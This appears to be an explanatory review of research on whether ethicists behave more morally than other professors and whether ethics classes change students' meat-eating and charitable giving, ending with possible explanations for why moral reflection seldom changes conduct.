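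The groups disagreed most about eating meat. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call it bad, but only somewhat less likely to have eaten meat at their last evening meal. They were slightly more likely to have done so than other philosophers. Within each group, though, people who called eating meat bad did eat less of it. Among ethicists, 27 percent of those who called it bad had eaten meat at their last evening meal, compared with 52 percent of those who didn't. Among professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 percent. None of the twelve respondents who gave meat-eating the worst possible rating had eaten any.

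Ethicists who condemned eating meat were about 25 percentage points less likely to eat it than ethicists who did not. Ethicists were also 41 points more likely than professors outside philosophy to condemn it. If the same relationship between opinion and behavior holds between the groups as within them, ethicists should have eaten meat less often than those professors by roughly 0.41 × 25, or 10 points. They ate it 8 points less often, with a 95 percent interval from 18 points less to 2 points more. The sample was too small to establish that the gap is real, but its size is about what we would expect if ethicists acted on their opinion of meat to the same limited degree as everyone else.

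Ethicists condemned eating meat more often than other philosophers did, by 15 percentage points, but ate it no less. Among women in philosophy born in 1960 or later, 81 percent called eating meat bad, yet 38 percent had eaten it the evening before, compared with 37 percent of everyone else in the survey. The researchers knew the birth years of only about half the sample, so this group must be small. Those who condemned meat but had eaten it the evening before were not necessarily hypocrites, because the question was about *regularly* eating meat, and a person can think the habit bad while eating it occasionally.

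Ethicists did better when measured by strict abstention. About 27 percent said they ate no mammal meat, compared with 20 percent of other philosophers and 13 percent of other professors. Perhaps moral argument persuades a few people to give up meat altogether but doesn't change how most others eat. A philosopher's preferred moral theory did not seem to matter. Peter Singer's case for vegetarianism is associated with consequentialism, roughly the view that morality is about producing good consequences, but philosophers who leaned toward consequentialism were no more likely than others to condemn eating meat or to have skipped it at dinner.

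Ethicists set a higher standard for charity than other philosophers or professors outside philosophy did. When asked what share of income the typical professor should give, 9 percent of ethicists answered zero, compared with about a quarter of each of the other groups. Excluding the zeros, ethicists' average answer was 5.9 percent of income, and the other two groups' was 4.8 percent. But among those who gave anything in 2008, ethicists reported giving an average of 3.7 percent, about the same as professors outside philosophy (3.6 percent) and more than other philosophers (2.6 percent).

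The survey also tested generosity by offering half the recipients a $10 donation to a charity of their choice if they completed the questionnaire, which took about ten minutes. Ethicists responded 59 percent of the time with or without the offer. The offer raised the response rate of other philosophers from 59 to 67 percent and that of other professors from 52 to 55 percent. The philosophers outside ethics were the least charitable group by their own account, but they were the only group whose response rate rose detectably, and that increase was barely larger than chance would produce. Indifference to a $10 donation is weak evidence about anyone's generosity, but the result is a reason not to rely heavily on the self-reports.

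Philosophers, especially ethicists, were also more likely than other professors to praise giving blood and to criticize people who are not organ donors, but ethicists, other philosophers, and other professors reported almost the same conduct. The groups differed little in their views on keeping in touch with their mothers or in how often they reported doing so, although 83 percent of professors outside philosophy reported contact at least twice a month, compared with 70 percent of ethicists.

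Bioethics Today argues that people may fail to act on their moral views for reasons beyond their control. For example, a professor's mother may have died years ago, and rules in the United States kept gay men from giving blood. The American questionnaire allowed for both possibilities. It asked people whose mothers had died to describe the last two years of their mothers' lives, and it let people say they were ineligible to give blood, as 38 percent of ethicists did. But the objection still applies to charity, because two professors with the same salary may have very different obligations at home.

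### What the correlations measure

Group averages can hide how individuals behave. Ethicists could vote as often as chemists on average even if the ethicists who care most about voting did most of the voting. The researchers therefore calculated the correlation between professors' attitudes and their conduct. A correlation of 0 means that knowing how strongly professors approve of voting does not help predict how often they vote, and a correlation of 1 means that it predicts this exactly. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in conduct that is associated with variation in attitude.

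| Attitude compared with conduct | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (state records) | .36 | .14 | .01 |
| Meat at last evening meal (self-report) | .28 | .17 | .24 |
| Days since contact with mother (self-report) | .13 | .45 | .09 |
| Share of income to charity (self-report) | .33 | .46 | .62 |
| All issues combined | .20 | .24 | .16 |

With all the issues combined, attitudes account for about 4 percent of the variation in ethicists' behavior, 6 percent in other philosophers' and 3 percent in other professors'. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. When the researchers counted only which side of neutral each opinion fell on, not how strong it was, the combined correlations were even closer, at .16 for ethicists and .15 for each of the other groups.

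A correlation shows only whether people with higher standards also do more than their colleagues, not how far they fall short of those standards. If every professor gave exactly half of what they thought right, the correlation between standard and gift would be perfect, even though every one of them gave less than they thought they should.

On voting, ethicists' views matched their conduct more closely than other professors' views did, but on charity they matched it less closely, possibly because reflection works differently in the two cases. However, ethicists voted just as often as everyone else, so their more developed opinions did not make them better voters. The simplest reading, according to *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, is that causes unrelated to philosophy determine how often professors vote, and that ethicists then fit their opinions to their habits. An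 ethicist who seldom votes, for example, is well placed to argue that voting matters little.

The researchers note that ethicists' voting rates were no more spread out than other professors', which fits the reading that ethicists' opinions don't drive their voting. If they did, conscientious ethicists would vote more than they otherwise would and skeptical ones less, which would widen the spread. But this is weak evidence, because a correlation of .36 would widen the spread by only about 7 percent, too little to notice in a sample of this size. Some ethicists may still vote more because of what they think.

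Ethicists may have come to believe that people should give more to charity without giving more themselves. Someone who teaches Singer's argument about the drowning child every year may well conclude that 3 percent of income is too little but still give 3 percent. Professors who have never considered the matter may assume that whatever they already give is about right, even if that is nothing. This would produce a high correlation, such as the .62 outside philosophy, but those professors would deserve little moral credit for it.

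The two figures also rest on different kinds of evidence. The voting figure compares an opinion with a public record, while the charity figure compares two percentages that the same person wrote down within a few minutes, and people like to appear consistent. Such self-reports can be misleading. Judged only by their claims, ethicists would seem unusually faithful to their principles about email, since their opinions about answering students correlated at .38 with the share of emails they *claimed* to answer, more strongly than in either of the other groups. But their opinions had no detectable connection with the replies they sent. Ethicists who called unresponsiveness bad answered 65 percent of the test messages, and the others answered 61 percent.

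Chance may also explain part of the contrast. When three groups are compared on several issues, one group or another will usually come out ahead, and the philosophers outside ethics did so on contact with mothers and on organ donation. The gap on voting between ethicists and those other philosophers is small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had no single explanation for the pattern and thought it probably had several causes, including faults in the questionnaire.

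### The survey in German-speaking countries and China

In 2019 two graduate students, one in philosophy and the other in psychology, published a replication of the survey, covering 417 professors in German-speaking countries. They registered their plan publicly before collecting the data, which made it harder to choose among analyses after seeing the results. They kept most of the American questions, with small changes such as a theft of €1,000 instead of $1,000, and added some of their own. Schwitzgebel advised them, so the replication was only partly independent.

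On nearly every issue, the study of German-speaking academics confirmed the American finding that ethicists do not report behaving better than other academics. The results on attitudes were less similar. American ethicists' views were either stricter than their colleagues' or about the same, whereas German-speaking ethicists and other philosophers were sometimes more lenient. This makes it doubtful that studying ethics generally leads people to more demanding views. Philosophers outside ethics reported answering fewer student emails than the other groups, though they thought it just as important to answer them.

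Vegetarianism was the exception. German-speaking ethicists condemned eating meat more strongly than other professors did and also reported eating less of it. A dozen psychological explanations have been proposed for this difference. Bioethics Today cites the difference as a reason to reject the general conclusion that ethicists behave no better than other professors. One favorable result among so many issues is a poor reason to say that ethicists behave better in general, but it matters a good deal to anyone who thinks that eating meat is the most serious wrong studied.

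The exception also departs less from the American survey than it first appears to. The American ethicists, too, reported more strict vegetarianism than their colleagues. The share who reported eating meat at their last evening meal was 8 points lower than among professors outside philosophy, a result compatible with a true gap of 18 points. About 30 percent of the German-speaking ethicists said they ate no mammal meat, close to the 27 percent of American ethicists who said so. Meat-eating differed more between the two samples than between the professional groups within each. The difference between the samples may reflect culture, or the decade between the surveys, in which many academics may have cut back on meat.

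A more serious weakness is that the evidence for the exception comes entirely from what professors said about themselves. Bioethics Today points out that the German-speaking study did not check any answers against records. Ethicists who condemn meat have more reason than their colleagues to understate how much they eat. The American data showed no sign that they did so. Among professors who claimed to eat meat at one to three meals a week, about a third of each group said they had eaten it the evening before, but that comparison involved only about 50 people per group. To check such answers, researchers would need purchase records, like the receipts used in later experiments on students' meals.

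A survey in mainland China followed in 2022. The researchers contacted 4,482 professors and received 368 responses. They asked about the issues from the earlier surveys and three more that concern Confucian virtues. The Confucian tradition treats the study of ethics as a way to improve oneself, so ethicists who work within it might seem especially likely to act on what they study. The professors tended to believe that ethical reflection leads to more and better moral behavior.

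On most issues, however, the Chinese ethicists did not differ significantly from other professors. They held stricter views about eating meat and paying dues to academic societies, and their reported behavior on those two matters was consistent with their views. The result on meat resembles the one among German-speaking professors, although most Chinese professors regarded eating meat as morally neutral. The result on dues differs from that of the American survey, in which about two-thirds of each group called paying them good.

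Only 8 percent of the professors contacted in China responded, compared with 58 percent in the United States. The American researchers had records for both respondents and non-respondents, so they could compare the two groups. Respondents were more likely to belong to the APA (68 percent compared with 52), voted a little more often, and answered slightly more of the test emails. People who fill in surveys are somewhat more conscientious than those who don't, at least in these respects. Because more than nine in ten professors in China did not respond, the distortion there could be much larger, and it could differ between ethicists, who were being asked about the subject of their own work, and other professors.

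### Seventeen measures together

Each of these studies could miss a small difference, but if ethicists were slightly better at everything, the small differences should add up. Schwitzgebel and Rust therefore combined 17 measures in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, drawing on the American survey and the results on books, fees, emails, voting, conference manners and colleagues' ratings of individual ethicists. They converted each measure into a rate of counternormative behavior. For example, they counted professors as falling short if they voted less than once a year or reported giving less than 3 percent of their income to charity. They compared ethicists only with other philosophers.

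The simplest way to combine the measures is to pool all the observations. Of 8,477 observations of ethicists, 1,763 (20.8 percent) were counternormative, compared with 2,022 of 9,568 (21.1 percent) for other philosophers. The difference is 0.3 percentage points in the ethicists' favor, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 points better to 0.8 points worse. Even the favorable end of that range would mean that ethicists fall short only about 7 percent less often than other philosophers. This limit is much tighter than any of the separate studies could set.

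But pooling the observations gives most weight to whatever was easiest to count. About half of the observations are of conference audiences talking, closing doors, and leaving cups and trash behind. About 2 percent are of charitable giving. The interval is narrow largely because the researchers observed so many cups, and it describes ethicists' conduct in general only if their manners at conferences are a good guide to the rest of their behavior.

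The alternative is to calculate the rate for each measure separately and then average the 17 rates, so that charity counts for as much as cups. On this method ethicists fell short 30.1 percent of the time and other philosophers 31.0 percent, again a difference well within chance. The rates are higher because rare failings, such as talking during a lecture, no longer dominate, while common ones, such as not giving blood, count for more. (The manuscript's table gives the share of other philosophers who were not organ donors as 31.7 percent, but its own counts, with 126 donors among 193 people, imply 34.7 percent. The slip could change the average by less than 0.2 points.)

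A weakness of equal weighting is that one unusual measure can shift the result. Ethicists' largest advantage by far was in self-reported charity, where 34 percent of them fell below the 3 percent line, compared with 58 percent of other philosophers. Without that measure, the averages would be about 29.9 percent for ethicists and 29.4 percent for the others. Ethicists' slight lead under equal weighting therefore depends on professors' unverified reports of their own giving.

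Neither method can detect advantages and failings that cancel out. If studying ethics made people more generous but also better at excusing themselves from small duties, the average might not change. The average could also be ordinary if some ethicists were unusually good and others unusually bad. The survey offers some evidence against such a split. When the researchers gave each professor a point for meeting each of seven norms, ethicists averaged 4.4, other philosophers 4.3 and other professors 4.5, and the scores were equally spread out in all three groups.

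Schwitzgebel and Rust acknowledge that they chose measures that were convenient and easy to count. They did not observe, for instance, whether ethicists speak more gently to their children. Neither method accounts for how much each failing matters. Someone who thinks eating animals is gravely wrong would give the question about eating meat at dinner more weight than all the instances of leaving cups behind and slamming doors combined. On that question, American ethicists did no better than other philosophers, while German-speaking ethicists, by their own account, did better than their colleagues.

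## What ethics classes do to students' behavior

Comparing ethicists with other professors cannot show what studying ethics does to a person, because the professors chose their own subjects. For example, if people who find it hard to behave well tend to go into ethics, the training could improve their behavior and still leave them no better than their colleagues.

Random assignment avoids this problem. If researchers toss a coin to decide which students study a topic, the conscientious ones are equally likely to land in either group. With enough students, the groups will be much alike before the class. If they differ afterward by more than chance would explain, something about the class probably caused it.

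### Meat, charity and lunch receipts

In 2017 Schwitzgebel tried something close to this at his own university with Singer and Bradford Cokelet, a philosopher at the University of Kansas. Cokelet and Singer had taught the ethics of eating meat and expected students to buy less of it afterwards, but Schwitzgebel expected no detectable change, because ethicists condemn eating meat more than their colleagues do but seem to eat about as much. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer said they knew of no earlier controlled study that measured how ordinary philosophy teaching affects behavior outside the laboratory without relying on students' own reports.

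The experiment covered 1,332 students in four large introductory courses, who met weekly in small discussion sections led by graduate teaching assistants. For one week, about half of the sections discussed eating meat and the rest discussed charitable giving. The meat sections read ten pages by the philosopher James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat does not justify the suffering of animals on factory farms. The charity sections read Singer's argument that it is wrong to spend money on luxuries instead of giving it to effective charities. Each group received a link to an optional advocacy video and spent 50 minutes discussing the arguments for and against. The charity sections were the control group. They also had a class on a demanding moral topic, so any difference in what the two groups ate would have to come from the topic and how it was taught, not from taking philosophy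 as such.

About a week later, 1,032 students answered an anonymous questionnaire. In the meat sections, 43 percent agreed that eating the meat of factory-farmed animals is unethical, compared with 29 percent in the charity sections.

To measure behavior, the researchers first gave students $10 vouchers for a campus restaurant. Only a third of the students used them, and 10 percent of each group bought a vegetarian or vegan meal. The 95 percent interval ran about six points in either direction, so this test could have missed a small effect. The researchers then obtained records of 13,642 campus food purchases by 495 of the students, who had paid with their ID cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, about the price of a cheeseburger, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases containing meat fell from 52 percent before the class to 45 percent after it among students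 who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 percent among those who had discussed charity.

Of the 133 students with at least five of these larger purchases after the class, only one appeared to have become a vegetarian. Most of the decline came from many students buying meat a little less often.

This result calls for caution, partly because the researchers had publicly registered their plan for the vouchers but not for the receipts, which they had not expected to get. The result also depends somewhat on which purchases are counted. In an analysis that accounted for repeated purchases by the same student and existing differences between the groups, the class lowered the odds that a larger purchase contained meat by 28 percent, with an interval from 3 to 46 percent. When small purchases were included, the estimate was 18 percent, with an interval that just reached zero.

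Assignment was not fully random either. In the spring term the researchers could sort most students into paired sections almost at random, but in the fall they could not, and two-thirds of the students with receipts came from the fall courses. The teaching assistants chose their own topics, and everyone who taught a meat section was vegetarian. Still, the two groups had bought meat at the same rate before the class, so the meat sections had probably not attracted students who were already giving up meat.

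### With and without the film

Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer addressed two of these doubts in a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (2023), by preregistering their analysis of the receipts and using teaching assistants with varied diets. They also tested whether the video explained the earlier result. In the fall of 2019, all 730 students in the analysis read and discussed Rachels's article, but only about half of the sections began with an eleven-minute video that included footage from factory farms. Nearly all the teaching assistants taught both kinds of section, which helped to separate the effect of the video from that of the teacher.

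The film made no detectable difference to what students said. Across all sections, the share who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 percent at the start of term to 54 percent after the class. At the end of each class, students could anonymously pledge to avoid such meat for 24 hours, and 36 percent did so in the film sections, compared with 41 percent in the others.

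The results for purchases are harder to interpret because only 113 of the students had used their cards. The researchers compared them with 226 students who took none of the courses.

| Share of purchases containing meat | All purchases, before and after | $4.99 or more, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, discussed charity | 28% → 29% | 52% → 52% |
| 2017, discussed meat | 28% → 25% | 52% → 45% |
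| 2019, not in the courses | 31% → 30% | 52% → 53% |
| 2019, discussed meat without the film | 30% → 25% | 50% → 47% |
| 2019, discussed meat with the film | 30% → 21% | 51% → 37% |

Without the film, the decline across all purchases was barely larger than chance would produce, and the decline among larger purchases was within the range expected by chance. The decline across all purchases was about four points greater with the film, so the film may have added something, but a gap of that size could easily be luck in a sample this small. The comparison with students outside the courses is also weaker than in a true experiment, because the researchers did not randomly assign students to the courses.

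Neither study could follow students for long. In the first, the effect showed no sign of shrinking over the several weeks covered by the receipts. In the second, the researchers had hoped to look for effects lasting a year or more, but the pandemic closed the campus restaurants, and the records end about two months after the class.

### A lecture on climate and health

The best evidence on how long the effects last comes from economics classes at Occidental College in Los Angeles. *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years* (Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante, 2023) describes a 50-minute talk that spent about 25 minutes on meat's contribution to climate change and 20 on the health benefits of eating less of it. The speaker ended by urging students to cut down, and the students received a list of the plant-based meals served in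 the dining halls. Control classes heard a talk on another subject.

Over three years and more than 100,000 meals, the talk reduced the share of meals containing meat by 5.6 percentage points relative to the control group. The estimated reductions were 4.6 points in the first year, 6.4 in the second and 9.7 in the third. Most of this apparent growth came from changes in which students were still at the college. Among the 145 students who bought meals in all three years, the reductions were 7.5, 7.9 and 9.7 points.

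Accounts of the first year differ. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say the students who heard the talk slowly returned to roughly their old habits by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Eating to Save the Planet*, a summary of the first paper on the trial, reports that the effect was stronger in the first semester but remained statistically significant over the full academic year. The three-year analysis deserves more weight because it covers twice as many meals and adjusts for the date and each student's earlier purchases.

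The study's weak point is its small number of classes. The trial's registration, *Environmental Awareness and Consumer Behavior* (2017), describes a pilot in which ten classes would be assigned by coin flip, five to each group. Random assignment of so few classes can't be relied on to produce similar groups, and here it did not. Before the talk, 59 percent of the treated students' meals contained meat, compared with 66 percent of the control group's. Comparing each student's meals with the same student's earlier meals corrects for a constant difference between the groups, but not for trends that already differed. The main result did hold up under statistical methods designed for small numbers of groups.

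### Pamphlets and a documentary

Other attempts at persuasion have done much less. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) gave 685 students on an American campus either a pamphlet about factory farming, which asked them to stop eating meat, or one about breeders mistreating puppies. They tracked about 200,000 meals. The factory farming pamphlet had no detectable effect overall, and the researchers could rule out a reduction of 1.9 points or more. They found small reductions in poultry and fish among men and in beef among women, but these disappeared after two months, and the researchers doubted that a second study would find the same pattern.

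This trial is hard to dismiss. It assigned students individually and recorded what they bought, and its results rule out an effect larger than about a third of the Occidental talk's.

Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, tested a 20-minute film on how animal products harm health, animals and the environment. Immediately afterwards, viewers were more than three times as likely as people who had watched an unrelated video to say they intended to eat less meat. But 12 days later, in a survey presented as a separate study, the two groups reported eating about the same amount of meat. A version with a pledge, goal-setting exercises and a reminder email did no better.

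These results cast doubt on what the Riverside students said about their pledges. A third of those who answered the later questionnaire claimed to have pledged and gone 24 hours without factory-farmed meat, but nobody checked. The receipts are less doubtful, since students did not know that anyone would look at their purchases.

### What moved the students

Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that a class might change behavior in three partly separate ways: through argument and facts, through emotion, and through social influence. Their experiments narrow the possibilities but cannot distinguish among the three.

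Vivid footage does not seem necessary, at least for changing opinions. A vegetarian teacher does not seem necessary either. In the follow-up, meat fell from 28 to 23 percent of purchases among students whose teaching assistants ate meat, and from 30 to 23 percent among those whose assistants did not. Classmates may matter more. The share of students who pledged ranged from 5 to 79 percent across sections, and one teaching assistant saw a student stand up and announce that they would pledge, which seemed to encourage the others.

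In the first experiment, the correlation between condemning factory-farmed meat and buying meat after the class was only −0.13, so opinion accounted for less than 2 percent of the variation in purchases. If the argument had worked by changing students' beliefs, those who came to think eating meat was wrong should have cut back the most, and the correlation should have been stronger. But a single short questionnaire measures belief crudely, which would weaken the correlation. Some students may also have already thought eating meat was wrong and needed only a prompt to act on that belief.

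The Occidental talk makes it even harder to attribute the effect to philosophy in particular. It used climate science, nutrition and a direct appeal instead of Rachels's argument about animal suffering, and its effect was about as large. The pamphlet discussed animal suffering but came without a class, and it had no detectable effect. Perhaps an hour in a room with a teacher and other students matters more than the kind of argument the teacher makes. The studies differ in too many other ways to settle this. A better test would vary the argument while keeping the class the same.

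### How far one topic can carry

The Riverside researchers chose meat as the topic partly because they expected teaching about it to change students' behavior. Many students had no settled opinion about it, each meal offers a clear choice, and most philosophers who write on the subject agree that Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Few moral questions have all these features. A student who resolves to be kinder, for example, doesn't face such clear choices.

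In the same experiment, students who had read Singer on charity were *less* inclined than the others to say they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented being lectured, or they may have understood better what they would have to give up, since Singer counts $200 a month on restaurant meals as a luxury. Nobody measured whether they gave more to charity.

A class can also change students' behavior without improving it. The assigned reading argued for one side, and an equally persuasive reading for a false conclusion might have changed their behavior just as much. Whether these students behaved better depends on whether Rachels is right about meat.

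### Experiments on giving

More recent experiments have tested whether arguments affect donations. In *Engaging Charitable Giving* (2022), Schwitzgebel, McVey and May had online participants read an argument for giving, a story about a child helped by charity, both, or a neutral text. Schwitzgebel recalls in Nautilus that in the first attempts, moving stories raised donations but the philosophical arguments never did. He and Cushman suspected that their own arguments were to blame, so they held a contest for better ones, which drew 90 entries.

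*Philosophical arguments can boost charitable giving* reports two experiments using a set of 90 arguments. In one, 2,161 people read either a neutral text or one of five promising arguments from the set. The arguments raised the amount people donated from a possible $10 bonus by about $1. In the other, 8,982 people each read one of the 90 arguments. Arguments did better when they mentioned children, described what a donation would achieve, or stressed how much good a small sum can do. Answering objections, which philosophers spend much of their time doing, did not seem to help.

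Schwitzgebel's preliminary analysis, *What Types of Argument Convince People to Donate to Charity* (2024), reports an average donation of $4.88 for the best argument and $3.40 for the rest. Some of that lead must be luck, because with about 100 readers per argument and donations this varied, the highest of 90 equally good arguments would probably have averaged about $4.15. The stakes were also low. Participants had a one-in-ten chance of winning $10 and decided in advance how much of it to donate, so promising an extra dollar cost them ten cents on average.

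A trial in Pakistan used a longer course and measured more demanding behavior. Mehmood, Naseer and Chen (2024), in *Altruism in Governance*, randomly assigned junior deputy ministers to different kinds of training in altruism. Those who learned about the usefulness of empathy visited orphanages and volunteered in poor schools more often. Their blood donations doubled, but only when the blood bank asked for their own blood type. The training lasted a month, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training Effective Altruism* (2022). This is good evidence that instruction can affect behavior other than eating, though a course on the value of empathy is quite different from a seminar that weighs arguments on both sides.

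The donation experiments recorded a single choice that participants made minutes after reading. A commenter on Schwitzgebel's analysis who teaches Singer's essay on famine had seen several students start giving to charity because of the essay. Those the teacher later asked had stopped after the semester ended.

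## Why moral reflection might leave conduct unchanged

A single class on the ethics of meat seems to have changed what some students bought for lunch, yet ethicists, who spend years on such arguments, behave much as their colleagues do. The ethicists' behavior is a problem for what Rust and Schwitzgebel call the "power of reason" view, on which explicit reasoning can do a lot to change people's moral opinions and thereby their behavior. They describe five possible explanations of the results and think the evidence is too thin to choose among them, even tentatively. Some of the explanations still fit the survey data better than others.

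An explanation has to account for ethicists' opinions as well as their unexceptional conduct. American ethicists held stricter views than their colleagues about meat and charity, and their opinions predicted their conduct about as weakly as other professors' opinions did.

### Reasons found afterwards

The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt thinks that intuition and emotion produce most moral judgments, and that people reason mainly to defend those judgments to others. He compares reasoning to a rider on an elephant that mostly goes its own way, and to a lawyer arguing for a client. In one of his studies, participants read about a brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of birth control, tell nobody and come to no harm. Most participants said it was wrong. A typical participant mentioned birth defects, was reminded of the birth control, tried another reason, and then said she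 knew it was wrong but couldn't explain why. Other researchers dispute what these interviews show.

If Haidt is right, ethicists have trained their reasoning but not the intuitions that drive their conduct. In *The Righteous Mind*, Haidt (2012) cites the studies of ethicists as support for this view and suggests that expertise in moral reasoning might even make behavior worse, by making people better at justifying themselves.

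Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016), in *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, say that a person rationalizes when she favors a conclusion because of something that is poor evidence for it, such as self-interest, and that same factor then biases her search for reasons. In their example, a newspaper seller gives Dana a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. To justify keeping it, she tells herself that he should learn to count, that his papers were wet last week, and that everyone keeps extra change.

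They suggest two tests. The first is whether Dana would have been just as confident if those reasons had not been available. She probably would have been, since she would have found others. The second is whether the same reasons would have satisfied her if she had nothing to gain. They probably would not have, since she would have condemned anyone else who kept the money. Neither test is conclusive, because even a biased reasoner may give up when she can find no plausible excuse, or may happen on a good argument.

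Philosophical training may not protect people from rationalization. Schwitzgebel and Ellis cite evidence that intelligent people are about as biased toward their own side as others are, and an ethicist who wants to keep a library book can search several moral theories for an excuse. Philosophers whose moral judgments an experimenter had biased have also endorsed general principles that fit those judgments.

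If ethicists were especially good at fitting their opinions to their habits, the two should match unusually well, but across all the issues in the American survey they did not. Schwitzgebel and Ellis infer that ethicists rationalize about as much as other professors. The opinions themselves are also a problem for the strongest form of Haidt's view. A professor who likes beef and reasons only to excuse himself should conclude that eating beef is fine, yet many ethicists condemned eating meat and ate it anyway. And presumably few of the philosophers whom Singer persuaded to favor giving away most of their wealth had hoped to reach that conclusion.

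Haidt accepts that reasoning sometimes changes minds, particularly in conversation. That leaves the weaker claim that private reasoning seldom changes conduct. This may well be true, but it comes close to restating the result it should explain.

### Improvements and excuses that cancel out

Moral reflection may have large effects, both good and bad. A professor who would rather skip a local runoff election might decide on reflection that she has no good excuse, and vote. Another might work out a theory on which keeping a library book does no harm, and keep it. Schwitzgebel (2015), in *The Moral Lives of Ethicists*, favors an explanation of this kind. He rejects the idea that philosophical reflection has no effect and thinks it damages people almost as often as it helps them.

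Rust and Schwitzgebel predict from this that ethicists will behave worse than others where common opinion is right but temptation is strong, because they can find arguments for breaking the norm. They also predict that ethicists will behave better where common opinion and inclination are both mistaken, because argument is one of the few ways to correct a shared error. The missing ethics books fit the first prediction. Lower meat consumption would fit the second, if eating meat is wrong. But only a few findings fit, and someone who decides what is right after seeing the data can make almost any pattern fit.

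The correlations between opinion and conduct also pose a problem for this explanation. An ethicist's opinion and conduct match more closely if she discovers a duty to vote and then votes, and also if she justifies not voting by deciding that she has no such duty. These two changes might cancel in the average voting rate, but they would not cancel in the correlations. Ethicists did show a closer match on voting, but not overall. The explanation could still hold if ethicists mostly excuse themselves on single occasions ("*this* runoff doesn't matter") without changing their general opinions, since the survey asked only about general opinions.

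In a milder version, reflection makes people better at telling what is permissible. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine someone resting on the couch while his spouse washes the dishes. He knows it would be better to help, but wonders whether he may stay put because he had the harder day or has been doing his share. If such thinking gets him off the couch about as often as it lets him stay there, he will do fewer impermissible things without doing more good overall. None of the studies could detect this, because they recorded whether a professor voted or replied, but not whether the professor had an adequate excuse.

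### Aiming to be about average

In *Aiming for Moral Mediocrity*, Schwitzgebel (2018) conjectures that most people aim to behave about as well as their peers, rather than to meet a fixed moral standard. On this view, an ethicist who becomes convinced that eating meat is wrong will think less of nearly everyone, including himself, but will keep eating it because most of the people around him do.

Schwitzgebel cites experiments on how other people's conduct influences behavior. In Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues rotated signs at the start of the paths. When the sign asked visitors not to remove the wood, 1.7 percent took some, compared with 8.0 percent when it said that many past visitors had taken wood. Other experiments suggest that people treat a good deed as permission for a lapse. Participants who had chosen products from a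 mostly "green" online store later shared less money and were more willing to lie for cash than those who had chosen from an ordinary store.

Schwitzgebel himself points out the limits of this evidence. Even with the sign that had the highest theft rate, 92 percent of visitors took nothing, so most of them may have been following a fixed rule against stealing. There are signs that journals favored positive results in research on whether good deeds make people feel permitted to behave worse. A replication of a well-known experiment of this kind, on sexism in hiring, confirmed the effect, but it was 0.1 points on a seven-point scale.

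Schwitzgebel's conjecture is better than Haidt's view at explaining why ethicists hold strict opinions but behave like other people, because it allows that argument can change what people believe. It has more trouble explaining differences among ethicists. Those who condemned eating meat were about half as likely as other ethicists to have eaten it the evening before, though both groups worked in the same kinds of department. Schwitzgebel can reply that vegetarians have vegetarian friends, or that they make up for their sacrifice by neglecting something else, such as students' emails. The second reply can be tested, because the American researchers had both dietary reports and email records for many of the same professors. Without such a test, that reply could be used to explain away almost any evidence of good behavior.

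Another objection is that most people think they are morally better than average, so if they were aiming for the average, they should feel free to slacken. Schwitzgebel compares them to a student who claims to be aiming for a B+ but works no harder after getting a C+. Such a student was only hoping for a B+, and we learn what people are aiming for by watching how they adjust. This is reasonable, but it means ordinary conduct alone can't establish what people are aiming for. Better evidence would come from telling ethicists that their colleagues give more than they do and seeing whether they raise their own giving to match.

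### Theory that seldom reaches daily life

Many ethicists say their work is too abstract to affect how they live. Michael Sigrist, who taught philosophy at George Washington University, develops this idea in *Why Aren’t Ethicists More Ethical?* (Blog of the APA, 2019). He distinguishes thinking to prove something from thinking to become more forgiving or patient. Textbooks cover torture, organ sales and abortion, which most readers will face rarely or never. Philosophers treat even topics from ordinary life impersonally. They ask whether it is permissible to create a human being, whereas Sigrist and his wife had to ask why they wanted children and how to keep exhaustion from making them short-tempered. He thinks the second kind of question changes people because they have to answer it from within their own lives.

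This explains why ethicists are no better at answering emails, a subject few philosophers write about. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Moral Lives of Ethicists* that it goes too far as a general account. Philosophers have also written about everyday conduct, including Aristotle on virtue, Kant on lying and Singer on giving to charity. Professional knowledge in other fields does seem to affect behavior, since doctors appear less likely to smoke than people of similar background.

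In Rust and Schwitzgebel's narrower version, an ethicist can examine only a few practical principles with professional care, and her conduct may improve only on those. Audiences at environmental ethics sessions left little litter, which fits this version, although the numbers were tiny and tidy people may prefer the subject. The findings on meat also fit to some extent. American ethicists reported eating mammal meat at 4.1 meals a week, compared with 5.3 for professors outside philosophy, though the answers to that question were unreliable. This version also explains why ethicists differ from other people more in opinion than in conduct, because following a principle takes effort beyond accepting it. It fits less well with the voting records, in which political philosophers voted no more often than other professors. They may study justice or legitimacy and not the duty to vote, but dividing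 the specialties more finely leaves fewer findings to test the idea.

Sigrist also rejects the charge of moral mediocrity. He argues that someone could eat no meat, give generously and still be a horrible person, because being good is mainly a matter of compassion, forgiveness and control of one's anger. If so, most of the studies measured the wrong things. Colleagues' ratings come closest to measuring these traits, and philosophers outside ethics did not rate ethicists higher. His point also doesn't explain why an ethicist who has concluded that she herself should not eat beef still eats it, even if her diet says little about her character.

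### A worse starting point

Ethicists may have started out behaving worse than their colleagues and then caught up. Rust and Schwitzgebel imagine people whose moral feelings are weaker or narrower in range than most people's, though not pathologically so. Such people might be puzzled that everyone else feels so sure about charity or promises, and go into ethics to work out the answers. Their reasoning might then bring their conduct up to the level that others reach by instinct.

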